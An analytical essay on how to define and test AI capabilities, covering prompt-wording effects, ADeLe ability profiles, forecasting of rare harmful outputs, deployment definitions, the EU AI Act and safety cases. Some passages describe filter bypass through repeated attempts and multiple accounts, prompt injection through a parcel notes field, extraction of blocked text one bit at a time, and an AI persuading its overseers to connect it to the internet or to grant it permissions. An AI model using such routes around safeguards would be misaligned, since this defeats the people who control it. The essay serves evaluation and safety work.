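Nobody knows the distribution of prompts either. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the theory behind AI tests, argue that a benchmark score is evidence from which testers infer a capability, and that the inference needs assumptions they rarely state. The simplest approach in educational testing treats a score as the sum of a true score and a random error that averages out over many questions. Jo and Wilson add a term for language models:

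```
observed score  =  true score  +  effect of wording  +  random error
```

One way to define capability by typical use is to assume that the effect of wording averages zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. The true score is then the average over those phrasings. Without some such assumption, nobody could tell a hard question from a badly worded one.

Benchmarks usually contain a single phrasing of each question, often from the same few writers. If their style suits a model and raises its score by 10 points, adding more questions from the same writers makes the estimate more precise but still about 10 points too high. Jo and Wilson recommend testing several phrasings of each question and treating them as a cluster when calculating the margin of error. They accept that no generator of phrasings can match the true distribution, since it is unknown.

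They also tested seven open models on eight tasks, with several wordings of each, and analysed the answers in four ways. Plain averages and item response theory, a method from educational testing that accounts for each question's difficulty, mostly ranked the models in the same order. But one Qwen model was equally accurate on two tasks and had a lower estimated ability on one of them, because that task's questions were easier.

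The other two analyses estimated separate skills. In one, poor results on recommending films could be attributed only to poor social reasoning. When Jo and Wilson added world knowledge to the list of skills, their estimates of the models' social reasoning rose markedly, even though the models' answers were the same, because missing knowledge could now explain many of the mistakes. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any one analysis is correct, and they ask testers to report what a higher score is supposed to mean and which sources of variation they averaged over.

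### Ability profiles

An average can't be carried over to a new mixture of queries unless the tester knows what makes some queries harder than others. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), a method meant to supply that information. *Nature* published the study on 1 April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026).

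Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 scales for rating what a question demands. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other people's minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two measure how unusual a question is and how long it would take a competent person to answer. Each scale describes its levels, from 0 for no demand to 5 and above, and gives three sample questions per level. For example, an Olympiad proof rates much higher than a simple sum on the scale for quantitative reasoning.

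GPT-4o then used these descriptions to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues ran 15 models on all the questions. To measure a model's ability on one scale, they took the questions on which no other demand was rated higher and plotted the model's success rate at each level. They fitted a curve to these rates and read off the level at which the model succeeds half the time. The results for the 18 scales make up the model's ability profile.

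For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences and got 62% of the relevant questions right. If a tester repeated the 699 questions at level 5 until they made up almost all of the test, the model's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level would be the same. Unlike the average score, the profile is designed not to depend on the mixture of questions.

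Profiles can also reconcile results that seem to conflict. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the institutions involved, reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more of the same abilities.

The ADeLe Team also contrasts the method with factor analysis, which looks for hidden factors behind many models' scores. Studies of language models have variously found three factors, two or just one, partly because each used different models and tests. ADeLe's scales are fixed beforehand, so testing one model doesn't change another's profile.

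To predict whether a model will answer a new question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a standard statistical method on the ratings, along with a measure of how easy each question is to guess. They judged the predictions with a statistic called AUROC. Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong. AUROC is the chance that the prediction was more optimistic about the first, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. These are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones:

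| Where the new questions came from | AUROC | Typical gap between predicted and actual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks included in the training data | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 4 points |

The last column matters more for a typical-use claim. To estimate a model's average success rate on its own customers' questions, a company could rate a sample of them and average the predicted chances of success. Errors on individual questions would largely cancel. A fine-tuned Llama model that read the questions directly predicted success as well as the ratings did on familiar tasks, but worse on unfamiliar ones.

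Microsoft's summary reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o perform on new tasks. That number matches GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which is a different measure and covers new questions from familiar tasks. For unfamiliar tasks, the ADeLe Team reports an AUROC of 0.85 for GPT-4o. An accuracy of 88% would also be less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate.

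The ratings describe what a question demands, not how it is worded, so they are unlikely to predict the swings in performance that come from small changes in layout. The ADeLe Team acknowledges that the first version dates from March 2025 and that much stronger models have appeared since. OpenAI's o1 already got 84% of the questions right, and Zhou and colleagues note a shortage of questions hard enough to challenge the best models. The scales would need many more questions at level 5 and above to measure the models of late 2026.

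### Whose use, and when

This definition assumes that someone can predict typical use. A developer can sample past conversations, but a new product has none, and people find new uses for a model as it improves. The error from a wrong prediction is limited by the share of queries it gets wrong. If changing 10% of the queries would turn the tested mixture into the real one, the two average scores differ by at most 10 points, so a model that scored 90% in testing would score at least 80% in use. This bound helps little when most use is new, but Wu and colleagues use it to extend their result from a finite list of settings to some infinite families.

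Past conversations can also give a misleading picture of a model's capabilities, because people stop asking for what doesn't work. Suppose that 90% of users' requests are for emails, which a model writes well 95% of the time, and 10% are for sums, which it gets right 40% of the time. Its average success rate is 89.5%. Once users stop asking for sums, the average rises to 95%, although the model has not improved.

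Users also learn to write better prompts. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 20% of the time with an ordinary prompt and 80% of the time with a clever one that 5% of users know. The average success rate is 23%. If a blog post spreads the trick to 60% of users, the average rises to 56%, and with a threshold of 50% the model has gained a capability without any change to its weights. The 23% figure would have been right as a description of that month's users, but as a fact about the model it would have badly understated what the model could soon do. A typical-use claim therefore needs a date as well as a population.

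Defining capability by typical use is acceptable for a company deciding whether to give its staff a model, since it wants to know about current users. It isn't acceptable for a company worried about attackers, because they look for the best prompt.

### One in a million

Averages also hide rare events. If a model gives a harmful answer once in every million queries, 99.9999% of its answers are harmless. Over a billion queries, it would be expected to give 1,000 harmful answers. A tester who tried 10,000 random queries would have a 99% chance of seeing none.

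As with the 60% success rate discussed earlier, the average doesn't show whether every query has a tiny chance of producing a harmful answer or one query in a million always produces one. An attacker could make far more use of that one query.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict such events from small tests. They estimated the probability that a query would produce a harmful answer, called its elicitation probability, rather than recording whether it did. A query that has never produced a harmful answer may still have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. For a particular harmful sentence, they could calculate this directly from the probabilities the model gives each token, without sampling any answers.

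Most queries have a negligible elicitation probability, so the risk comes mainly from the few with the highest. Jones and colleagues found that these highest values grow predictably with the number of queries. If p is the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds, then

```
−ln p  =  C × n^(−k)
```

where C and k are constants that the tester estimates from the ten highest values in the test. Here is an invented example in which −ln p halves with every tenfold increase in n:

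| Rarity of the query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% |

A test with 1,000 queries can supply the first two rows, and the formula forecasts the other two. A tester who looked at one answer to each query would probably see nothing wrong, but the formula forecasts that among 100,000 queries of the same kind, there will be one that works more than a third of the time.

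A typical-use definition measures the average elicitation probability. The highest probability among n queries connects this average with the best case. It is near that of an ordinary query when n is small, and as n grows it approaches the highest that any query in the distribution could give. The existential definition also counts prompts that nobody would ever send. Jones and colleagues make the related point that deliberately searching for prompts that produce a behaviour can find cases too rare to come up in practice and can miss cases that will.

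Many queries that are each unlikely to produce a harmful answer can also add up to a substantial risk. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk separately from the risk of the worst query.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested their method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries per substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with what happened in sets of up to 90,000 queries. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, misuse forecasts were that close 86% of the time.

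The main method's estimates were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale, although nearly all the probabilities were very small. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten highest, was off by a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

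Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, but a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled many answers to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

They also tested ordinary use, without attackers. They wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a business gives a model, for jobs such as sales and medical advice. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power or avoid being shut down. When no system prompt in the small test had made the model more than 50% likely to choose the bad option, the forecasts for the larger set were off by 14 points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. Multiple-choice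 answers may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts freely.

The longest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion extends the line a thousand times further than that, and the team could not check whether it stays straight. The results also depend on which queries happen to be among the ten highest.

The method's main assumption is that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that attackers adjust their queries to the model. They suggest running the forecast continuously on real traffic, so that a developer can see the highest elicitation probability rising and act before the behaviour appears. That would pick up gradual changes in use, but only for behaviours the developer has already thought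 to measure.

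## Defining capability for a specified deployment

A company that runs a model on its own servers can decide which requests reach the model and what happens to the answers. A deployment definition treats those decisions as fixed. It assigns a capability to a particular system, which includes the model, its instructions, tools, filters and permissions, and the people who can use it. The same weights can then have a capability in a hospital's software and lack it in a parcel company's.

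Let d stand for everything the company has fixed, and U for all the ways of making a request that the system still accepts. With the other symbols as before, the definition is:

```
M in deployment d can do T   ⇔   for some u in U,  S(M, d, u, T) ≥ θ
```

This definition still contains the words "for some", but testers no longer have to argue about which conditions to admit, because the system accepts some requests and rejects others. The deployment also helps to set the threshold θ. Carro and colleagues point out that the ability to classify matters more in healthcare or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment.

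### General and deployment-specific abilities

Harding and Sharadin adapt their evaluation protocol to deployment-specific claims, which are about what a system can do in a particular use. To find out whether a system can add, a tester first learns which pairs of numbers it will receive and how large an error its users can accept. The tester then holds fixed whatever the developer holds fixed, which for a chatbot on a website leaves only the prompt to vary. When checking whether the model is attempting the task, the tester makes only changes that could occur in use. If every user writes in English, for example, the tester does not need to reword a sum in Portuguese.

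Restricting the changes in this way has the odd result that memorisation can count as a deployment-specific ability. A model that can answer only the questions whose answers it has memorised lacks the general ability, but Harding and Sharadin count it as having the deployment-specific one if its users never ask anything else. Their vase expert Kevin could likewise earn a living at an auction house that handles only vases he has already seen. His employer would notice nothing wrong until a new vase arrived, so a deployment claim is as vulnerable to distribution shift as a typical-use claim.

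A deployment can also lack an ability that its model has. Many commercial chatbots have a filter, a separate program that checks the model's answers and blocks harmful ones. Real filters make mistakes, but Harding and Sharadin imagine a perfect one that blocks hate speech every time. The model and filter together can't produce hate speech, but the model itself still can, because the filter hasn't changed its weights and wouldn't hinder anyone who ran the model without it. They compare this to a vase in thick bubble wrap. Someone who can break vases keeps that general ability even though they can't break this vase while it is wrapped. Some philosophers would say the wrapping masks the ability.

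If a system's filter is imperfect, what a user can elicit depends on how many attempts they get. Suppose a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000 and attempts are independent. Somebody who makes 1,000 attempts then has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer through. If the company closes an account after five blocked answers, the chance per account is only 0.5%, but an attacker with 100 accounts has a 39% chance. The system's capabilities therefore depend partly on how the company manages accounts.

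Ordinary testing can't show that a filter is perfect, because the filter would have to handle every possible answer correctly, including answers in a code that only the user can read. A filter that allows only answers from an approved list is easy to check, but it limits the system to answers its makers have already written.

### Affordances

In 2023, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, proposed a vocabulary for the same problem. They worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Their central term is affordances, the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that are available to a system. An internet connection is an affordance, and so is a large number of users. They use it to separate three kinds of capability:

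| Capability | What the system could do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | With any affordances anyone can imagine | A chatbot can hold a conversation even if its weights are in storage and no computer is running it |
| Contextual | Now, with the affordances it has | A system with no internet connection can't browse the web |
| Reachable | With the affordances it has and any others it could obtain from there | A system that can't add six-digit numbers can do so if it can browse to an online calculator |

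Giving a system more affordances expands its contextual and reachable capabilities but doesn't change its absolute capabilities. Ordinary training, by contrast, may greatly increase a model's absolute capabilities while the model can still only predict the next token of its training text.

Sharkey and colleagues include more in the system than Harding and Sharadin include in the model. They count the standing instructions and any retrieval database, a store of documents from which a program can copy relevant passages into the prompt. Suppose a company adds the manual of a hacking tool to its assistant's instructions, and the assistant can then attack computers. Harding and Sharadin would call this the same model under new background conditions, while Sharkey and colleagues would call it a system with different absolute capabilities, which may need a new audit. The wider definition suits a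 deployment claim better, because the company is deploying the manual with the model. It also makes the Kalamang case simple, since the system can translate only when it includes the grammar book.

Reachable capabilities are the hardest to test because they depend on the people and programs around the system. Suppose a parcel company's assistant has no tool for issuing refunds but can email a clerk, who issues one whenever it asks. Refunds are then a reachable capability of the assistant but not a contextual one. Sharkey and colleagues give the extreme case of a highly capable system that can only exchange messages with researchers through one terminal, but persuades them to connect it to the internet.

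*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) offers a simpler account for agentic systems, which carry out tasks with tools. It defines a system's capabilities as the actions the system can take on its own with its tools and resources, such as running code or changing documents. A company can list these actions by reading the system's settings, and can scrutinize systems with longer lists more closely. But the list doesn't show how well the system does anything. A system with a code tool has the capability of running code even if none of its programs work.

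### Forty questions

Harding and Sharadin note that in some customer-service systems, users can only choose from a menu, and a program turns each choice into a prompt they never see. Suppose the parcel company's menu has 40 questions. If the company has fixed the weights, the prompts and the order of the calculations, each choice always produces the same text, so there are only 40 possible answers. Someone can read them all in an hour and then know everything the system can do for a customer.

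If the program samples tokens, its answers vary, and the company has to estimate how often each question gets a bad answer. As in the earlier calculation, about 300 runs without a bad answer show that the rate for one question is below 1%. To claim this for all 40 questions with 95% confidence overall, the company needs 666 clean runs of each, or 26,640 in total. That is still a small job for a computer, if the company has a reliable way to judge the answers.

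A company that can approve all 40 answers in advance could simply store them and switch the model off. A model is worth running only when the answers depend on something that varies, and each thing that varies multiplies the number of prompts:

| What the prompt can contain | Possible prompts | How to test the system |
|---|---|---|
| One of 40 questions | 40 | Read every answer |
| One of 40 questions, in one of 5 languages | 200 | Read every answer |
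| The same, with one of 12 delivery statuses and one of 200 depots | 480,000 | Run every prompt and check the answers with a program |
| A free message of up to 1,000 tokens | About 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ | Sample, and search for prompts that cause trouble |

Running all 480,000 prompts takes less than six days at one second per answer. All four systems can use the same model weights, but customers of the one with the text box can ask for a poem or a computer virus, so the company again has to consider whether some prompt can elicit the capability.

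Open text can also reach the model without a text box. Suppose the parcel record has a notes field that the program copies into the prompt. Anyone who sends a parcel can then write to the model, even though the customer asking about it can only press buttons. Web pages, emails and shared documents raise the same problem, so a tester has to trace every piece of text in the prompt back to the people who could have written it.

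If users can type anything into the deployed system, its capabilities again depend on what some prompt can elicit, but under a smaller set of conditions than the existential definition allows. The customer can't fine-tune the model, raise the temperature or give it new tools. If a message can have at most 500 tokens, the Kalamang grammar book, at about 100,000 tokens, won't fit in one. The deployment therefore sets the length limit, which testers have to choose by judgment under a resource-bounded definition. The limit has to cover the whole conversation, though, because if the program keeps the full history, a user can paste in the book over 200 messages.

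### Where a car can drive itself

Engineers already make limited claims of this kind about automated vehicles. SAE International, which publishes standards for the car industry, uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as certain roads, areas, speeds, weather and times of day. At level 4 on SAE's scale, a car drives itself without relying on a person to take over, but only inside its domain, a limit that level 5 removes. The claim that a car can drive itself is therefore incomplete without the conditions. Rules that California adopted in 2018 required manufacturers to declare the domain before offering driverless cars to the public, and to certify that the cars could not drive themselves outside the declared areas.

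A self-driving car's domain limits the situations the car will meet but doesn't list them. Dry city streets in daylight still contain more arrangements of cyclists, vans and roadworks than anyone could list, so testing a car in its domain is more like testing a language model that accepts any text than one whose users choose inputs from a menu.

A car is also more likely to detect that it is leaving its domain, because it has a map, a clock and rain sensors. The parcel company can tell its assistant to discuss only parcels, but deciding whether a message is about parcels is itself a language task that a model can fail. For example, a customer might disguise a request for malware as a question about the software that prints the labels.

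### Intended purpose

The EU AI Act applies a similar idea to all kinds of AI systems. Its definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, describe a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and evidence of its intention includes instructions, advertising and technical documents. The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which is close to a deployment definition of capability.

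Under the EU's AI Act, how strict the rules are depends partly on what a system is used for. A system that filters job applications counts as high-risk, but one that uses the same model to answer questions about parcels normally wouldn't. European Parliament Research's guide *AI Act* (2025) gives December 2027 as the date when the rules for the Act's listed high-risk uses begin to apply, and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

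The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025), by the law firm White & Case, criticises this definition for leaving open whether the provider, the customer or somebody else determines the intention. The Act's definition of intended purpose partly answers this by naming the provider. Foreseeable misuses are still hard to identify for a system that accepts any text.

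A provider could try to avoid the strict rules by describing a powerful general assistant as a tool for harmless office work. The European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to prevent this. If a provider presents a system as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where its capabilities make them feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it. Officials therefore have to judge what the system could do for people who ignore the label, so a rule about purpose still depends partly on a broader idea of capability.

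The Act defines general-purpose models by their ability to do many different tasks well, rather than by their purpose, and the definition applies however providers sell or release them. It ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. European Parliament Research describes the law as regulating systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The Commission's 2021 proposal used risk categories for systems, and the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on models during the negotiations. The obligations for models apply in addition to those for systems, according to a recital in *AI Act Documents*, an online copy of the law.

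Carnegie Endowment (2025), a policy research organisation, sees serious objections to both approaches. Rules about use can raise costs for the businesses that adopt AI and so burden developers indirectly, often more than rules about models would. Rules about models regulate the wrong thing, because powerful systems now combine several models with other software. The Act's two-part design avoids relying on either approach alone, but it has the problems of both.

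### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a related proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, rather than the single agent able to do anything that many people had pictured. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a machine part, with bounded resources and time. The collection could be as general as anyone liked, because some services would develop new ones, but no single system would need to have all the abilities.

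Drexler also separated learning from competence. A system can learn a great deal during development and go into use with learning switched off. Its abilities would then be fixed, and someone could test them against the task.

GPT-3 appeared a year later and weakened this part of the proposal. Its weights don't change in use, but in-context learning lets users give it tasks its developers never considered. Companies now often build a service by putting instructions and filters around a general model, which is cheaper than training a new model for each task. A translation service built this way may have unbounded abilities despite its bounded description, since a user can paste in a request for a poem instead of text to translate.

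A company can still limit what such a service can do by restricting its output. If a program around the model accepts only "positive" or "negative" as an answer, the service can classify film reviews but can't write an essay, whatever the prompt. But a user could slowly extract forbidden text by asking whether the next letter is in the first half of the alphabet, then halving the remaining possibilities with each question. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to identify a letter or a space, so a text of 1,000 characters would take 5,000 questions, if the model answered them all consistently. At a limit of 50 questions a day, that would take 100 days.

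Drexler's approach works best when the task needs only a narrow kind of input or output. It helps less with assistants that people buy for their ability to do almost anything.

### Arguing that a system can't do harm

Defining capability for a specified deployment makes it much easier to prove that a model lacks some capabilities. Suppose the parcel company gives its assistant a refund tool, and the payment server rejects any refund above €50. No prompt can get the assistant to issue a €500 refund through that tool, and the company can establish this by checking the server, without testing any prompts.

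This works for actions that pass through a checkpoint outside the model. It works badly for harmful information, because once the model has written dangerous instructions, only a filter can keep them from reaching the user.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, recommend concentrating on such outside limits to reduce the risk that people lose control of AI systems, because researchers don't yet understand well enough how a model's own capabilities and tendencies contribute to that risk. They recommend that a company examine the setting, the use, the affordances (such as an email tool) and the permissions (such as a rule that the assistant may write only to staff addresses). They apply the computer security principle of least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. They also warn that future systems may manipulate people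 into granting more permissions.

A safety case puts such limits into a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Engineers use safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) urges AI developers to commit to using them when they decide whether to deploy a system, and suggests that governments consider them as a way to check compliance with future rules. For the parcel assistant, a case against large fraudulent refunds might rest on three claims:

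- The payment server rejects refunds above €50.
- The server allows each customer at most one refund a month.
- The clerk who handles larger refunds checks the parcel record before paying and doesn't rely on the assistant's email.

Only the clerk's behaviour is hard to verify, and by this argument someone needs to verify it. The argument's general form doesn't depend on the model being weak. The 2024 paper *Safety Cases*, which used GPT-2 as its example of a harmless model, separates the claim that a system lacks dangerous abilities from the claim that control measures would stop it from using them.

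A safety case depends on its assumptions. If each of the three claims has a 95% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is about 86%. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, including those about what the testing covered and missed. When a safety case relies on limits outside the model, many of these assumptions concern staff, servers and contracts, which testing the model does not check.

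### Weights without a fixed deployment

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control of d, because anyone can then download them, leave out the filter, write new instructions, attach tools and train the model further. The deployment definition then has almost nothing to hold fixed, so the useful question is what somebody could do with the weights and a given amount of computing power. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that developers publish weights only after showing that the risks are small, because it is extremely hard to protect society once a dangerous system has spread.

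Keeping a model's weights private fixes its deployment only until the weights are leaked or stolen. Sharkey and colleagues expect theft to become more likely as models improve, because better models are more valuable. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* therefore describes two kinds of audit to keep a system from getting too many affordances. Deployment audits check that a company isn't granting them deliberately, and security audits check that it isn't doing so by accident.

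A developer that sells access to a model also has no single deployment to test, because its customers build thousands of products with it. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, notes that developers rarely test general models with a specific task in mind. It advises readers to ask what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. By that standard, a model's score on a science exam is weak evidence about a customer's tax assistant, so the customer has to test the assistant directly.

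The customer might not realise that this is its job. *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, published by CEE Legal Matters, describes a hypothetical firm that starts screening CVs with Microsoft's Copilot although Microsoft's policy forbids it. This changes the tool's purpose to a high-risk one, so the firm could take on a provider's legal duties. The firm has not altered the software, so a test of only the model and its settings would not detect the change.

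### Combinations

People can also combine systems that are harmless on their own. Suppose one assistant can read customer records but can't send anything, and another can send emails but can't read the records. If an employee connects them, the pair can leak the records. The EU's definition of foreseeable misuse mentions interaction with other AI systems, but no provider can foresee every other product its customers use.

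*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) treats this as a problem of logic. It describes a system by its initial abilities and the rules for what those abilities make possible together. In this example, one rule would be that reading records and sending email together allow a leak. A program applies the rules until nothing new appears, which gives everything the system can reach, and it repeats the calculation when somebody adds or removes a tool. To check a newly formed group of systems, it compares their combined abilities with a precomputed list of the smallest dangerous combinations.

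The method is fast and works well for tools with clear functions, but it can find only the dangers that follow from rules someone has written down. A language model's starting abilities are uncertain, and no one can list all the ways that text from two chatbots might be useful together. A company can apply the method to its own tools and permissions, but it cannot see which other assistants a customer is using.

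### When to test again

A claim about a deployment holds only while the deployment stays the same, so a company needs rules for when to repeat its tests. Under the EU AI Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment, and that affects compliance with the high-risk rules or alters the intended purpose. A provider can therefore cover routine updates in its initial assessment, but that assessment then has to be valid for every planned version.

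Sharkey and colleagues want an audit of any proposed change in a system's affordances, including its users, tools, scaffolds and filters. They also want new tests when a retrieval database changes. A database that the company builds beforehand needs checking once, while one that grows during use needs constant checking. For further training, they would match the audit to the expected gain in capability, because the amount of training is a poor guide to that gain. They cite a method that greatly improved a model's results with 0.1% to 1% of the computation used in its original training.

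These changes affect earlier test results in different ways:

| Change | What happens to the earlier results |
|---|---|
| New weights or further training | They describe a different model and are only a guide to the new one |
| New instructions or documents | The system may have learned a new task from its prompt |
| A new tool or wider permissions | Claims that an action was impossible need checking again, for the new tool alone and with the others |
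| Access for new groups of users | The mixture of queries changes, and attackers may get more attempts |
| A new purpose | The scoring rule and the success threshold may no longer be suitable |
| A newly published prompting method | Failed searches for a harmful prompt are out of date |

A company whose assistant accepts free text has to watch for new jailbreaks and repeat its search when one appears, even if it hasn't changed the software. The company with 40 buttons doesn't need to do this, as long as nobody outside the company can write any of the text that goes into its prompts.
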